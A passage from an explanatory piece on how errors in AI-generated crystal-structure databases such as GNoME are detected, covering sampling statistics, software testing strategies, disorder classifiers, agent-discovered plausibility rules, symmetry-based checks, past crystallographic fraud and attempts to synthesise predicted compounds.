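If the checker recognises only a fraction s of the wrong entries they look at, the chance of finding an error is 1 − (1 − sp)ⁿ. A checker who misses half the errors has a 14% chance of finding one in the example instead of 26%, and 30 clean checks are consistent with an error rate of 19%. If nobody can recognise a certain type of error, no number of checks will find it. This is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising medical evidence, tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were whenever a trial reports no harm.

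False alarms matter too, particularly when errors are rare. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of correct entries, 30 checks of a perfect list have a 45% chance of producing at least one false rejection. In a list where 1% of entries are wrong, about two thirds of this checker's rejections would be mistaken, even if the checker never missed an error. A random audit of a good list therefore needs a check considerably more reliable than the list.

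### Checking where errors are likely

If all 3,800 errors fall within a recognisable 5% of the list, such as compounds that put two rare earths on separate sites, then a fifth of the 19,000 entries in that category are wrong. An expert who makes all 30 checks there has a 1 − 0.8³⁰, or 99.9%, chance of finding at least one error. The expert should expect to find six, while an auditor who makes 30 random checks across the whole list should expect to find 0.3. The auditor would need about 670 checks to reach the same 99.9%, so knowing where to look saves about 640 checks in this example.

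If the errors are scattered evenly, the suspect category has the same 1% error rate as the rest of the list, so the expert's chance of catching an error is again 26%, the same as a random audit's. The expert does worse than a random audit only when the category has a lower error rate than the rest of the list. An expert who is unsure of their suspicion could make 15 checks inside the category and 15 outside.

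| Location of the 3,800 errors | 30 random checks | 30 checks in the suspect 5% | 15 checks inside, 15 outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the suspect 5% | 26% | 99.9% | 96% |
| Half in the suspect 5% | 26% | 96% | 81% |
| Scattered evenly | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| None in the suspect 5% | 26% | 0% | 15% |

The second row is probably closer to real lists than the first. Even a fault that causes only half of the errors can make an expert's spot check very effective. But that check will never find the other half, and its success with the familiar errors could easily make it look more thorough than it is.

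An expert can use existing knowledge to pick out a suspect category before finding any errors in the list. For example, a chemist may already know that neighbouring rare earths tend to mix.

### Noticing that errors are alike

Without such prior knowledge, an expert has to infer the pattern from the errors that turn up. How many this takes depends on how many types there are. If errors come in three types, any five errors must include two of the same type. If there are T equally common types, the probability that k errors include a repeat is

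1 − (1 − 1/T)(1 − 2/T) … (1 − (k − 1)/T).

If errors are equally likely to be any of 1,000 types, the chance that at least two of five errors share a type is about 1%. An even chance of seeing a repeat would take 38 errors, and at a 1% error rate an auditor would need about 3,800 random checks to find that many. Finding five takes about 500 checks. An expert can recognise a rare fault from a few examples only if those examples come from something other than random sampling.

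Error types are unlikely to be equally common in practice, which makes repeats easier to find. Suppose that one type accounts for 30% of the errors and every other error is unique. An expert who finds five errors then has a 47% chance of seeing at least two of the common type. The expert may notice one substantial pattern fairly quickly, even when most errors have nothing in common.

The formula also assumes that the expert knows what counts as a type, but any two compounds have something in common. About 61% of GNoME's crystals, for example, had a partial substitution somewhere in their ancestry, so five unrelated errors would all share that feature 8% of the time. A rarer feature is better evidence that errors are related, since two or more of five unrelated errors would fall in a given 5% of the list only about 2% of the time. But an expert who looks through 50 such features after seeing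 the errors has a 68% chance of finding one that two or more of them share, even if they are unrelated, assuming the features are independent.

A new sample can show whether the suspicious feature is linked to errors. Suppose that 1% of the entries on the list are wrong and the expert checks 30 more entries with the feature. If the feature is irrelevant, the chance of finding two or more errors is 4%. If every error has the feature, and 5% of the list has it, the chance is 99%.

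### Showing that errors are common, explaining them and removing them

People who say that experts "caught" a system's mistakes may mean that the experts showed that the error rate was high, found the cause, or identified the wrong entries so that others could remove them. These tasks depend to very different degrees on patterns in the errors.

A random sample is enough to show that the error rate is high. Patterned errors can mislead an expert who checks only the suspect category. If that category makes up 5% of the list and the expert finds six errors in 30 checks, the expert has shown that about a fifth of the category is wrong, which is 1% of the list. The error rate for the whole list would be 20% only if the rest were just as bad. If the rest had no errors, 20% would be too high by a factor of 20.

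A single error is sometimes enough to find the cause, if someone can follow the calculation back to the step that went wrong, as the A-Lab group did when it traced the failure to make YbMoO₄ to a poor ytterbium pseudopotential. Other errors, such as LaMnO₃'s wrong energy, have several possible explanations, and the investigator must look for errors in other compounds to choose between them. If the errors are truly idiosyncratic, though, explaining one gives no information about the next.

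Clustering matters most for removing the wrong entries. If the errors are scattered, checking a share of the list removes about the same share of the errors, so verifying 19,000 entries would remove about 190 of the 3,800. If the errors all lie in the suspect category, checking the 19,000 entries in that category would remove all of them. A curator could also delete the category without checking anything, but this would also lose 15,200 correct predictions.

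Whether any of this is practical depends on how long each check takes. At the A-Lab's rate of 58 compounds in 17 days, 30 attempts would take about nine days, 19,000 would take 15 years and the full 380,000 would take 305 years. A failed attempt also would not prove that the prediction was wrong. If errors were scattered, a chemist could therefore estimate roughly how bad a list is, provided the error rate was not too low, but could not remove the errors without a much faster check.

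### Testing by category in software engineering

Software engineers have argued over a similar choice since the 1970s. They test a program by running it on some of its possible inputs, and an input that makes the program fail corresponds to a wrong prediction in a list. A tester can pick inputs at random or use partition testing, which means dividing them into categories and trying some from each. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the dispute to two books. In 1978, Thayer and colleagues recommended random testing for a program's final tests, but Myers wrote in 1979 that it was probably the poorest method of all.

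Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, ran simulations and found surprisingly little difference between random and partition testing. Most people had expected partition testing to do better, since it uses knowledge about the program. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, rebuilt the model and varied its settings. The original simulations used 25 or 50 categories, with one test in each. Each category had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all of its inputs and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of them. With 25 categories, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests. Across the settings Hamlet and Taylor tried, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing.

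The crystal list helps explain this result. Suppose the list is divided into 20 categories of equal size, all 3,800 errors are in one of them, and a checker knows the categories but not which one is bad. One check in each category has a 20% chance of finding an error, because only the check in the bad category can find one, and a fifth of the entries there are wrong. Twenty random checks across the whole list have an 18% chance, while twenty checks in the bad category have a 99% chance. Almost all of the expert's advantage therefore comes from knowing which category to suspect, and very little comes from dividing up the list.

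Hamlet and Taylor reached the same conclusion by changing the model. Making each category more uniform, so that its inputs came closer to all passing or all failing, had little effect. When they made random tests less likely to fall in failure-prone categories, random testing became as little as 77% as effective as partition testing. They concluded that partition testing's advantage comes only from extra sampling in regions where failures can occur. They proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on the parts of a program most likely to fail, such as routines written by the least experienced programmer or routines that a coder feels uneasy about. A chemist who checks the rare-earth pairs first is taking much the same approach.

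Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, used algebra instead of simulation. They showed, in a result Chen and colleagues restate, that partition testing is never worse than random testing if the categories are equal in size and receive equal numbers of tests. With one test per category, the chance of missing every failure is the product of the terms (1 − θᵢ), where θᵢ is the failure rate in category i. These terms average 1 − θ, where θ is the overall failure rate. A product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when the numbers are equal, so this chance is at most (1 − θ)ᵏ for k categories, which is the chance that k random tests miss every failure. The two methods tie when every category has the same failure rate.

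This guarantee does not hold when the categories differ in size. In the last row of the table above, splitting the checks 15 and 15 lowered the chance of finding an error from 26% to 15%. Chen and colleagues report a proof that testing each category in proportion to its size is the only allocation rule that never does worse than random testing, wherever the failures are. But the gain is small. With 40 checks of the crystal list, the rule puts two in the suspect 5%. If all the errors are there, the chance of finding one is 36%, compared with 33% for 40 random checks. In an experiment on published programs with deliberately inserted faults, a refined version of the rule improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average. The rule is for testers who know nothing about where the failures are, and its proponents agree that a tester with good information may do better by departing from it.

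Later work was more favourable to partition testing. Gutjahr (1999) treated the failure rates as uncertain and showed that earlier comparisons, which had taken them as known, systematically favoured random testing. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) argued that some earlier conclusions about partition testing's inefficiency were incorrect. Neither result makes categories useful if they are unrelated to the failures. Good categories also take time to work out, and the tester could spend that time on more random tests, a trade-off that *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* examines. In the 25-category simulation, random testing needed only seven extra tests to match the benefit of the categories. But judging a very large number of random test results requires an automatic way of telling right from wrong, which Hamlet and Taylor say programmers usually don't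 have.

Adaptive random testing, a method from 2001, is designed to exploit clusters of errors without knowing where they are. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) explains that inputs that cause failures tend to be neighbours, so an input close to one that passed will probably pass too. In the original version, the tester draws several candidate inputs at random and measures how far each is from the nearest input already tested. The tester then runs the candidate with the greatest distance and repeats the process until something fails.

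How well this works depends on the shape of the failing region. Chan and colleagues distinguished three patterns, which can be pictured by plotting a program's two numerical inputs on a square. Failures fill a compact patch in a block pattern, form a long narrow band in a strip pattern, and are isolated dots in a point pattern. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) reports their view that blocks and strips are probably more common than points. The unlikely orderings in GNoME's list would look like a strip. Whether two metals mix depends partly on how close their radii are, so the doubtful pairs would lie along the diagonal of a plot of one metal's radius against the other's. Idiosyncratic errors would be points, so a checker could not infer from one correct prediction that its neighbours were also correct.

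In one study that Huang and colleagues summarise, adaptive testing improved effectiveness by between 1% and 52% across twelve numerical programs. In another study, of eight program units, the changes ranged from −2% to 9%. The original version's computing time grows with the square of the number of tests, though this would hardly matter if each test took hours in a furnace. A more serious obstacle for materials is that the method tends to work less well when the inputs have many dimensions. Applying it to materials would require defining a distance between compounds, and a sensible one would probably involve many properties of both composition and structure.

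Checks aimed at a suspected weakness can also go out of date. Hamlet and Taylor point out that once programmers have corrected the faults a category was meant to expose, there is no reason to think that passing those tests still means anything. Suppose a new generator handles rare-earth mixing correctly and chemists keep checking the rare-earth pairs. Thirty clean results would limit the error rate in that 5% of the list to 9.5%, but they would put no limit on the error rate in the other 361,000 entries.

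## Database-wide tests built from the critics' findings

Once Cheetham and Seshadri had described the fault in GNoME's predictions, other researchers could write programs to check the whole list for it. Each group had to replace the judgement that two metals "would almost certainly mix" with something a program could compute. One group used the chemical formula, another used the symmetry of the predicted structure, and a third looked for a matching disordered crystal in the ICSD. Their figures for GNoME range from 0.73% to 84%.

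### Predicting disorder from the formula

In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) started from measured crystals rather than GNoME's mistakes. They analysed 219,719 ICSD entries and found some kind of disorder in 47% of them. Part of this was positional disorder, in which a site is sometimes empty or an atom may sit in any of several nearby places. Compositional disorder, the kind at issue in the disputes, affected about a third of all entries.

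For every pair of elements, they counted how often the two share a site in compounds that contain both. Rare earths often share sites with one another, while positive ions (cations) and negative ions (anions) almost never do. Two elements need similar radii and electronegativities to share a site, but many pairs that are similar still don't share one, so a rule of thumb based on size would give many false alarms.

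Jakob and colleagues therefore trained a neural network that takes only the formula as input. Each element is represented as a list of numbers summarising its chemistry, weighted by the element's share of the formula. The network processes the elements one after another and returns a probability that the compound is compositionally disordered. The group left out positional disorder and kept only crystals measured at room temperature and normal pressure, because disorder depends on temperature and pressure. That left 118,684 entries, 35% of them disordered. The group used 60% of the entries for training, 10% for tuning and 30% for testing.

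The network classified 90% of the test entries correctly. Calling every compound ordered would have scored 65%, and a simpler method that uses only the most mixing-prone pair in each formula scored 75%. The 90% may somewhat overstate the network's accuracy, because the group divided the entries at random and many formulas have several entries, so some of the test formulas may also have been in the training data.

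They then applied the network to the 554,054 structures in GNoME's released data, which outnumber the 381,000 because they include structures slightly above the hull. The network marked 84% as probably disordered. At a stricter threshold, where it wrongly flags just under 5% of the ordered crystals in the ICSD test set, it still marked 80%. For Materials Project entries without an ICSD match, the figures were 47% and 39%.

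If the 5% false-alarm rate also held for GNoME, at least 79% of its compounds would be prone to disorder. But Jakob and colleagues warn that GNoME's formulas differ greatly from the training data and that their estimate is quite uncertain. For the true share to be only 50%, the network would have to wrongly flag at least 60% of the ordered compounds, twelve times its rate on the ICSD. An error that large seems unlikely, though nobody has measured the rate on formulas like these. The University of Bayreuth's press release about the work, *New Study Reveals Limitations of AI-Based Material Prediction* (2025), calls the tool reliable and omits the warning.

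A high share is plausible for two other reasons. Many of GNoME's compounds have four or more elements, which makes it more likely that two of them will mix. GNoME also searched for compositions missing from earlier computed databases. Those databases took only ordered crystals from the ICSD, so compositions known for disorder would have appeared to be missing.

Jakob and colleagues also tried the network on the critics' cases. It flagged as disordered nine of the ten compounds that Cheetham and Seshadri drew at random, and the tenth contains actinium, which is rare in the training data. For the A-Lab, it flagged 16 of 23 compounds with a known disordered version. (Leeman and colleagues count 24, but Jakob and colleagues leave out one that needed human help.) It also flagged MatterGen's TaCr₂O₆. Somebody had already called all of these compounds disordered, so the checks measure how often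 the network misses a case but not how often it raises a false alarm. The checks are also not fully independent, since some of the known disordered versions are in the ICSD and may have been in the training data.

A flag applies to a formula, not a structure, so if GNoME had listed two arrangements of terbium and samarium for the same compound, both would get the same verdict. The two labels also simplify the chemistry. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (Peng and Zhong, 2026) explains that order is a matter of degree. A metal might fill 70% of one type of site and 30% of another, and a crystal that looks random on average can still have preferred neighbours. Some flagged compounds may therefore form with part of the predicted order.

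The classifier uses regularities in how elements mix, which it learned from measured crystals, so it doesn't depend on GNoME's errors recurring. It would classify TbSmSeO₂ the same way if that were the only doubtful entry in the list. The critics showed that mixing was the thing to test for.

### Eight rules learned from damaged crystals

In *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis*, Song and Cheng (2026) looked for general rules that real crystals obey and faulty ones break. Language-model agents proposed the rules, wrote code to test them and tried to refute the ones that seemed to work. Between 27 July and 14 August 2026, the agents evaluated about two million candidates. Eight survived, which Song and Cheng call the Plausibility Rules for Inorganic Structures (PRIS).

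The agents needed examples of faulty crystals, so they made them by damaging measured ones in five ways:

- squeezing the crystal by 15–30% along one direction
- expanding it by 20–40% in all directions
- moving the atoms at random, typically by 0.3 to 0.8 ångströms
- swapping two cations with different charges
- swapping a cation with an anion.

Several rules compare the distance between a cation and an anion with the sum of their usual radii. Others use the electrostatic energy of an ion at its site, which depends on the charges of all the ions around it. Law 8 uses bond valence, an estimate of a bond's strength from its length. The valences of the bonds around an ion should add up to that ion's charge.

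| Law | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The closest cation–anion contact is at least 0.735 times the sum of the radii (0.804 in the stricter versions) |
| 2 | In a sufficiently ionic compound, that closest contact is at most 1.05 times the sum |
| 3 | If the anions have few neighbours (3.333 or fewer on average), the average contact is at most 1.081 times the sum |
| 4 | The electrostatic energy per unit of charge varies by at most 31.45 eV between sites |
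| 5 | No site has an electrostatic energy above 15.17 eV |
| 6 | In a sufficiently ionic compound, no bond joins two ions of the same sign |
| 7 | At most two thirds of the sites are inequivalent |
| 8 | The bond valences around the ions differ from their charges by at most 71% on average |

The mineral spinel, MgAl₂O₄, shows why one law is not enough. Its closest contact is 0.99 times the sum of the radii. Squeezing the crystal lowers this ratio to 0.76, which breaks the stricter form of Law 1, and expanding it raises the ratio to 1.28, which breaks Law 2. Swapping a cation with an anion leaves the ratio at 0.99, which breaks neither law, but it creates eight bonds between ions of the same sign, which breaks Law 6.

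Song and Cheng combined the laws into sets of increasing strictness. On crystals not used to choose the thresholds, Law 1 alone passed 99.2% of the real ones and detected 28.9% of the damaged ones. The strictest set, with all eight laws, detected 91.1% of the damaged crystals but passed only 81.8% of the real ones. Results were about the same for compositions the agents had never worked with. On a separate benchmark, the strictest set detected 87.9% of the damaged crystals and passed 83.0% of the real ones. The usual check on generated structures, which only rejects those with atoms too close together, detected 1.6% of the same damaged crystals with a cutoff of 0.5 ångströms and 3.2% with a cutoff of 0.7.

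### Counting distinct sites

Law 7 is the rule that bears most directly on the critics' complaint. Two sites in a crystal are equivalent if one of its symmetry operations moves the first onto the second. A program finds the symmetry operations, allowing for differences in position of up to 0.01 ångströms, and sorts the sites into groups of equivalents. The law then requires

number of inequivalent sites ÷ number of sites ≤ 2/3.

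La₂SeO₂, the known compound that TbSmSeO₂ resembles, has five atoms in its smallest repeating cell. The two lanthanum atoms are equivalent and so are the two oxygens, so with selenium there are three inequivalent sites out of five, a ratio of 0.6, and the structure passes. If terbium replaces one lanthanum and samarium the other, no symmetry operation can exchange them. The oxygens also become inequivalent, because one is closer to terbium and the other to samarium. All five sites are then inequivalent, so the ratio is 1 and the structure fails.

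The test misses some artificial ordering. In ordered Mg₃NiO₄, the oxygen at the centre of the cubic cell has six magnesium neighbours, while the oxygens on the edges have four magnesium and two nickel. Together with one kind of nickel site and one of magnesium, that makes four inequivalent sites out of eight. The structure therefore passes with a ratio of 0.5, even though the A-Lab's sample shows no sign of this order. The ratio also depends on the choice of cell. MgO has two inequivalent sites out of eight in its cubic cell, but two out of two in its smallest cell, which would fail.

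Because Law 7 needs no information about charges or radii, Song and Cheng could apply it to any GNoME entry. They drew 5,000 at random from the 554,054, and 40.64% failed, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. In the groups of Materials Project structures they examined, between 11% and 16% of experimentally recorded crystals failed. Every GNoME structure in the sample with the lowest possible symmetry failed, as did nearly all those whose only extra symmetry was a mirror plane. Song and Cheng also scored seven crystal generators with the full rule set and found large differences.

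A crystal can have many distinct sites for reasons other than similar metals, so a failure alone doesn't show that they are to blame. Song and Cheng searched 150 of the failing structures for pairs of chemically similar elements. They found such a pair in 113, gave both elements the same label, and recalculated the symmetry without moving any atoms. This brought 78% of the 113 within the law. The relabeling raised the symmetry in 79% of the 113, but in none of 27 real crystals that contained similar elements.

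The recalculation allowed positions to differ by up to 0.1 ångströms, ten times the original limit. Some allowance makes sense, because metals of slightly different sizes pull their neighbours into slightly different positions. A looser limit can also make sites count as equivalent without any relabelling, but this probably doesn't explain most of the result, given the 27 real crystals.

About 88 of the 150 failures therefore seem to come from artificial ordering. If the 150 are typical, such failures make up about 24% of the whole GNoME list. The other 62 have no similar pair, or have one that doesn't fully account for the failure. Some of them may be sound predictions of crystals with low symmetry.

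### What it costs to swap the metals

Relabelling shows that the symmetry is low because the program treats two similar elements as different, but not whether they would occupy separate sites in the crystal. To find out, Song and Cheng took 23 of the relabelled GNoME entries and 10 experimental structures, listed every distinct arrangement of the similar elements, and computed each arrangement's energy with DFT. Scrambling the order raised the energy by a median of 0.0001 eV per atom in the GNoME entries and 0.036 eV per atom in the experimental structures.

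At 1,000 °C, entropy favours mixing in Mg₃NiO₄ by 0.031 eV per atom. The energy advantage of the ordered arrangement is just about large enough to offset this in a typical experimental structure in this comparison, but about 300 times too small in the typical GNoME entry. Song and Cheng estimate that the atomic arrangements become interchangeable below 300 K, about room temperature, in 18 of the 23 GNoME entries and in none of the 10 experimental structures.

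This is the most direct computational evidence for the critics' view, because it doesn't rely on what similar elements usually do. But it comes from a small group that Song and Cheng had selected for containing similar elements, so it can't be used to estimate the share of all GNoME entries that would mix.

More accurate energy predictions would not have removed the fault, because many other arrangements have almost exactly the same energy as the predicted ones. Song and Cheng relaxed 150 GNoME structures using a machine-learned model of the forces between atoms, and these released a median of less than 0.001 eV per atom. The structures were already at energy minima, and DFT calculations on 20 of them agreed.

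### Why another test finds less than 1%

Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Order-(Dis)order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*, treat an ordered structure as the possible "child" of a disordered "parent", which has higher symmetry because the elements share sites. Their program restores symmetry operations that the ordering may have removed and works out which elements would then have to share a site. For TbSmSeO₂, restoring the centre of symmetry would put terbium and samarium on the same site. The program then searches the ICSD for a disordered crystal that matches.

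The method found disordered parents for 21 of 35 A-Lab compounds, or 60%. In 16 cases, the parent was the one Leeman and colleagues had named. In three others, they had suspected a parent but not identified one. One of those three was K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃, whose identity was still in doubt after the two groups proposed different known phosphates.

Yet the program found disordered parents for only 367 of 50,000 GNoME structures, or 0.73%, compared with 6.13% of the ICSD's own ordered crystals. Yamazaki and colleagues call the GNoME figure a lower bound and warn against reading it as an error rate, which would make GNoME's predictions seem far more trustworthy than the ICSD's crystals. The program counts a structure only if someone has already made and recorded the disordered crystal, and nobody has tried most of GNoME's compositions. It also concentrates on ordering that leaves the size of the repeating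 cell unchanged, so it may miss some ordering that changes the size.

The search is also stricter than Cheetham and Seshadri's, which accepted one rare earth in place of another. It would match TbSmSeO₂ only to a disordered crystal that contains both terbium and samarium.

| Test | What counts as a positive result | Share of GNoME |
|---|---|---|
| Jakob and colleagues' classifier | The formula resembles those of disordered crystals | 80–84% of 554,054 |
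| Song and Cheng's Law 7 | More than two thirds of the sites are inequivalent | 40.64% of 5,000 |
| Law 7 with relabelling | Treating similar elements as one removes the failure | about 24%, estimated from 150 failures |
| Yamazaki and colleagues' family trees | The ICSD already contains a disordered parent | 0.73% of 50,000 |

The figures are compatible, because a compound can be prone to disorder without having an unusual number of distinct sites, and can have both properties without anyone having made it. They show that the critics did not just happen to pick a few bad examples. Even the 24% estimate means that more than 100,000 entries share the same fault, so a chemist who read a few dozen at random would almost certainly have come across it. None of the figures measures the share of GNoME's predictions that would fail in a laboratory.

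### Falsified crystal reports

More than a decade earlier, crystallographers had dealt with a different kind of recurring error. In January 2010, the journal *Acta Crystallographica Section E* announced the retraction of 70 papers from two research groups at the same university because their crystal structures were fake. Retraction Watch's *Crystal myth* reported 11 further retractions about a year later. The forgers had taken genuine diffraction data for a known compound, changed one or more of the elements and presented the result as new. They might replace copper with zinc or nickel, for example, and slightly alter the cell dimensions to disguise the copying. They used one set of measurements to produce 18 supposedly different structures.

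The journal already ran automatic checks on its submissions using checkCIF, a service of its publisher, the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr). The service examines the standard file in which crystallographers report a structure. According to the IUCr's *letter from the president*, crystallographers had thought of these checks as a protection against fraud.

Ton Spek of Utrecht University noticed the problem while testing validation software on back issues. Some structures had odd distances between the metal and its neighbours. Others raised alerts in a test that compares how far two bonded atoms vibrate along their bond. The two values should be nearly equal, but if the report names the wrong element, the fitting procedure compensates for the wrong number of electrons by exaggerating or understating that atom's vibration. Investigators followed up the alerts and found swapped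 metals and structures that shared the same data. They then used a program to compare data files and searched other papers by the same authors.

Here, as with the A-Lab's samples, an anomaly in a single structure could start the inquiry. Two different compounds can't produce identical measurements, so repeated data turned a suspected mistake into proof of fraud and led investigators to the other papers. Editors had rejected a number of similar submissions before 2010, but each had looked like an isolated case of incompetence or an honest mistake.

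Song and Cheng used this episode to test PRIS. They swapped ions in known crystals while keeping all atomic positions the same, then compared six of their laws with four types of coordinate check they had reprogrammed from the crystallographers' validation methods.

| Ions swapped | Coordinate checks detected | PRIS detected |
|---|---|---|
| Two cations | 19 of 69 (28%) | 62 of 69 (90%) |
| A cation and an anion | 40 of 83 (48%) | 82 of 83 (99%) |

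PRIS has the advantage because its laws on electrostatic energy and bond valence depend on which ion occupies which site. But the comparison covers only part of what checkCIF can do. The vibration test and the check of data files against each other, which exposed the real forgeries, need measurements that a computed structure doesn't have. Both types of swap were also among the five kinds of damage the agents had used to choose the laws.

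The forgers' swaps were also harder to detect than the agents'. The agents exchanged cations with different charges, which upsets the electrostatic energy. The forgers exchanged metals such as copper, zinc and nickel, which all commonly carry a charge of +2, so swapping them leaves the electrostatics unchanged and alters the expected bond lengths only slightly.

Song and Cheng ran PRIS on four retracted structures that are identical except for the metal, which is copper, nickel, manganese or iron. All four broke Laws 1 and 8. In all four, the closest contact was 0.53 times the sum of the ionic radii. The four metals have different radii, so a contact involving the metal should have given different values. The failures probably come from the organic part of the structure, where atoms share electrons and sit closer together than ionic radii suggest. If so, PRIS rejected the four fakes for a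 reason unrelated to the forgery, and would also reject a genuine compound with the same organic part.

### Good crystals that fail and bad ones that pass

About 17% of real crystals fail the strictest PRIS set. If 1% of a list of 380,000 entries is wrong and the benchmark rates apply, the rules would flag about 3,300 of the 3,800 wrong entries, along with 64,000 correct ones. Deleting every flagged entry would therefore remove mostly correct ones, since only about one in twenty would be wrong. The flags are still useful for choosing which entries to check, because 30 checks among the flagged entries would have a 78% chance of finding an error, compared with 26% for 30 checks of the whole list.

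Filters that learn what chemists can make have the same problem. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* applied two such models to GNoME's 554,054 structures and kept 92,310. The models rejected six of the 17 tested structures that match crystals already made in a laboratory. They accepted Ho₅Ru₂O₁₂ but rejected the versions with dysprosium, thulium and lutetium in place of holmium, although chemists have made all four and all have the same structure type.

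The PRIS laws might miss a new kind of error, because the agents chose them for their ability to detect five kinds of damage. Law 1 can't detect an expanded crystal, since expansion only lengthens the contacts between atoms. If the five kinds had not included expansion, the agents would have had less reason to keep Law 2, which 96% of expanded crystals break. Some candidate laws detected the damaging procedure itself rather than a chemical fault, and the agents discarded them after further tests.

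To test how far the rules generalise, Song and Cheng repeated the selection five times, leaving out one kind of damage each time. They report that the laws chosen this way also detected the omitted kind. This is encouraging, but the test is fairly easy. All five kinds of damage change either the distances between ions or the charges at their sites, so laws chosen for four of them have a good chance of working on the fifth.

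The GNoME audit is arguably a better test. Artificial ordering of similar metals wasn't among the five kinds of damage, since the agents swapped only cations with different charges, but Law 7 still picked out a large group of structures with that fault because such ordering lowers symmetry, as random displacement and most swaps also do. A general rule can therefore catch an error that nobody designed it to catch, provided the error disturbs something the rule measures. However, Song and Cheng already knew from Cheetham and Seshadri's critique that GNoME's symmetries were suspicious, and the relabelling that showed what the failures had in common relies on the critics' explanation.

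Other errors would be hard for any of these tests to detect. For example, the A-Lab's target Ba₆Na₂Ta₂V₂O₁₇ had the wrong stacking of layers. Its formula is correct, so the classifier would return the same result for the right and wrong structures. Both stackings probably have ordinary distances and charges, in which case both would pass Laws 1 to 6 and Law 8.

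## Attempts to make the predicted compounds

A test run over a whole database can find only the kinds of fault it measures. Trying to make a compound can also reveal unforeseen problems, because the compound may fail to form for a reason nobody has thought of. Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 predicted compounds and reported what each attempt produced. Their results give some idea of how many failures the critics' complaints explain and what remains unexplained.

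### Choosing and melting the targets

All 34 compounds contain three elements, at least two of them metals. The A-Lab's disputed products were mostly oxides and phosphates, so this is a test on different chemistry. The targets came from three lists, each based on a rough idea of what might make a prediction more likely to succeed:

- List A has entries from the Materials Project and the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD) within 100 meV per atom of the hull. Nobody had reported a compound of the same three elements, so the group thought these systems might hold undiscovered ones.
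- List B has entries on the OQMD hull in systems with exactly one reported three-element compound. The group expected the hull to be more reliable there.
- List C has entries on the hull of the Alexandria database for which Jakob and colleagues' classifier gave a disorder probability below 0.2.

The group used arc melting, in which an electric arc melts pieces of the elements together under argon. Each melt took 15–30 seconds, and they flipped and remelted each sample several times. This is much quicker than firing and regrinding powders, but the sample cools fast, which can preserve a disordered arrangement of atoms that is stable only at high temperature. They therefore annealed eight of the samples at 1,000 °C for a week.

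They then measured X-ray diffraction patterns and identified the phases by hand, which left several patterns only partly explained. For a second attempt, they wrote a program that compared each pattern with known structures, the databases' predictions and a fully disordered version of every ordered structure. The last comparison tested every pattern for the critics' main complaint. The program often missed phases that made up less than about 10% of a sample, so the group looked for those by hand.

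To decide whether a sample was ordered, they calculated how strong the peaks from ordering should be and compared this with the noise. In Hf₂MoIr, for example, the predicted separation of molybdenum and iridium would add a peak at 23.6° with about 4% of the main peak's intensity. A peak that strong would have been easy to see, but the pattern is flat there, even after a week of annealing.

### What formed

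| Outcome | List A | List B | List C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A predicted structure on the hull | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| A different structure with the target's composition, above the hull | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Some other disordered mixture | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Several other phases | 1 | 7 | 3 | 11 |
| Not the prediction, but otherwise unidentified | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
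| Total | 10 | 16 | 8 | 34 |

Di Gianluca and colleagues count the eight compounds in the first two rows as having formed. Chemists had already reported three of these (YSnCu, ScCrC₂ and YCoSi), but the group found those reports only in a later, more thorough literature search. A 1974 paper had listed the composition of a fourth, YCoSi₃, without giving its structure. In a fifth, YAl₃Cu₂, aluminium and copper mostly occupied their predicted sites, but the structure type was already known for the same elements in different proportions. The remaining three, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, are ordered compounds that nobody had reported in any form.

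Three of the eight compounds had the right composition but not the arrangement of atoms originally selected. OQMD predicted one structure for GdPt₂Ge, but the sample had another, which Alexandria ranks as the most stable. YCoSi and YCoSi₃ formed in structures that OQMD places 32 and 8 meV per atom above the ones it predicted. These differences have little to do with similar metals mixing, and a check of the formula alone could not detect them.

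None of the three new compounds came from List C, the only list chosen with the disorder classifier. That list had the highest success rate, but all five of its successes were known compounds or close to known ones. With so few compounds, this could be a coincidence. It could also be a side effect of the classifier, because a model trained on crystals that chemists have already made may favour similar compositions. Di Gianluca and colleagues make the related point that the strongest tests of such models are on compositions nobody has examined.

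Attempts to make 26 of the 34 targets failed, so an experimenter who tried three at random would have had a 99% chance of at least one failure. Experimenters could therefore have discovered that the predictions were unreliable without relying on any pattern in the errors, but explaining why the 26 failed is harder.

### How many failures were due to disorder

The table shows ten disordered versions of predicted structures, but for three of them the measurements cannot distinguish order from disorder. Two of these, Al₈FeCo₇ and Al₄FeCo₃, contain iron and cobalt, which have 26 and 27 electrons, so any peaks from ordering the two metals would have at most 0.04% of the strongest peak's intensity. The ordered and disordered models fit equally well. Neutron diffraction could distinguish them, because iron and cobalt scatter neutrons very differently. The third is Al₂MnAu₆, where the peaks that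 would reveal the ordering of manganese and aluminium are too weak to see above the noise. If all three are ordered as predicted, 11 of the 34 targets would have formed.

Di Gianluca and colleagues call their conclusions about two other compounds provisional. ScPd₅Au₂ lost 16% of its mass during melting, and its scan started at too high an angle to include the most informative peak. The best model for PtNiGe₂ doesn't explain one of the strongest peaks. The remaining five cases are fairly secure. In one of them, Gd₃Sn₆Co, the disorder consists of cobalt atoms filling only some of the sites of one type, rather than two metals sharing those sites.

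ScPd₂Au formed disordered mixtures, not all of which were related to its predicted structure, and one of the phases in the ScPd₂Cu sample may be a disordered version of the target. Disorder therefore accounts for at least five of the failures and probably no more than twelve, or somewhere between a fifth and a half.

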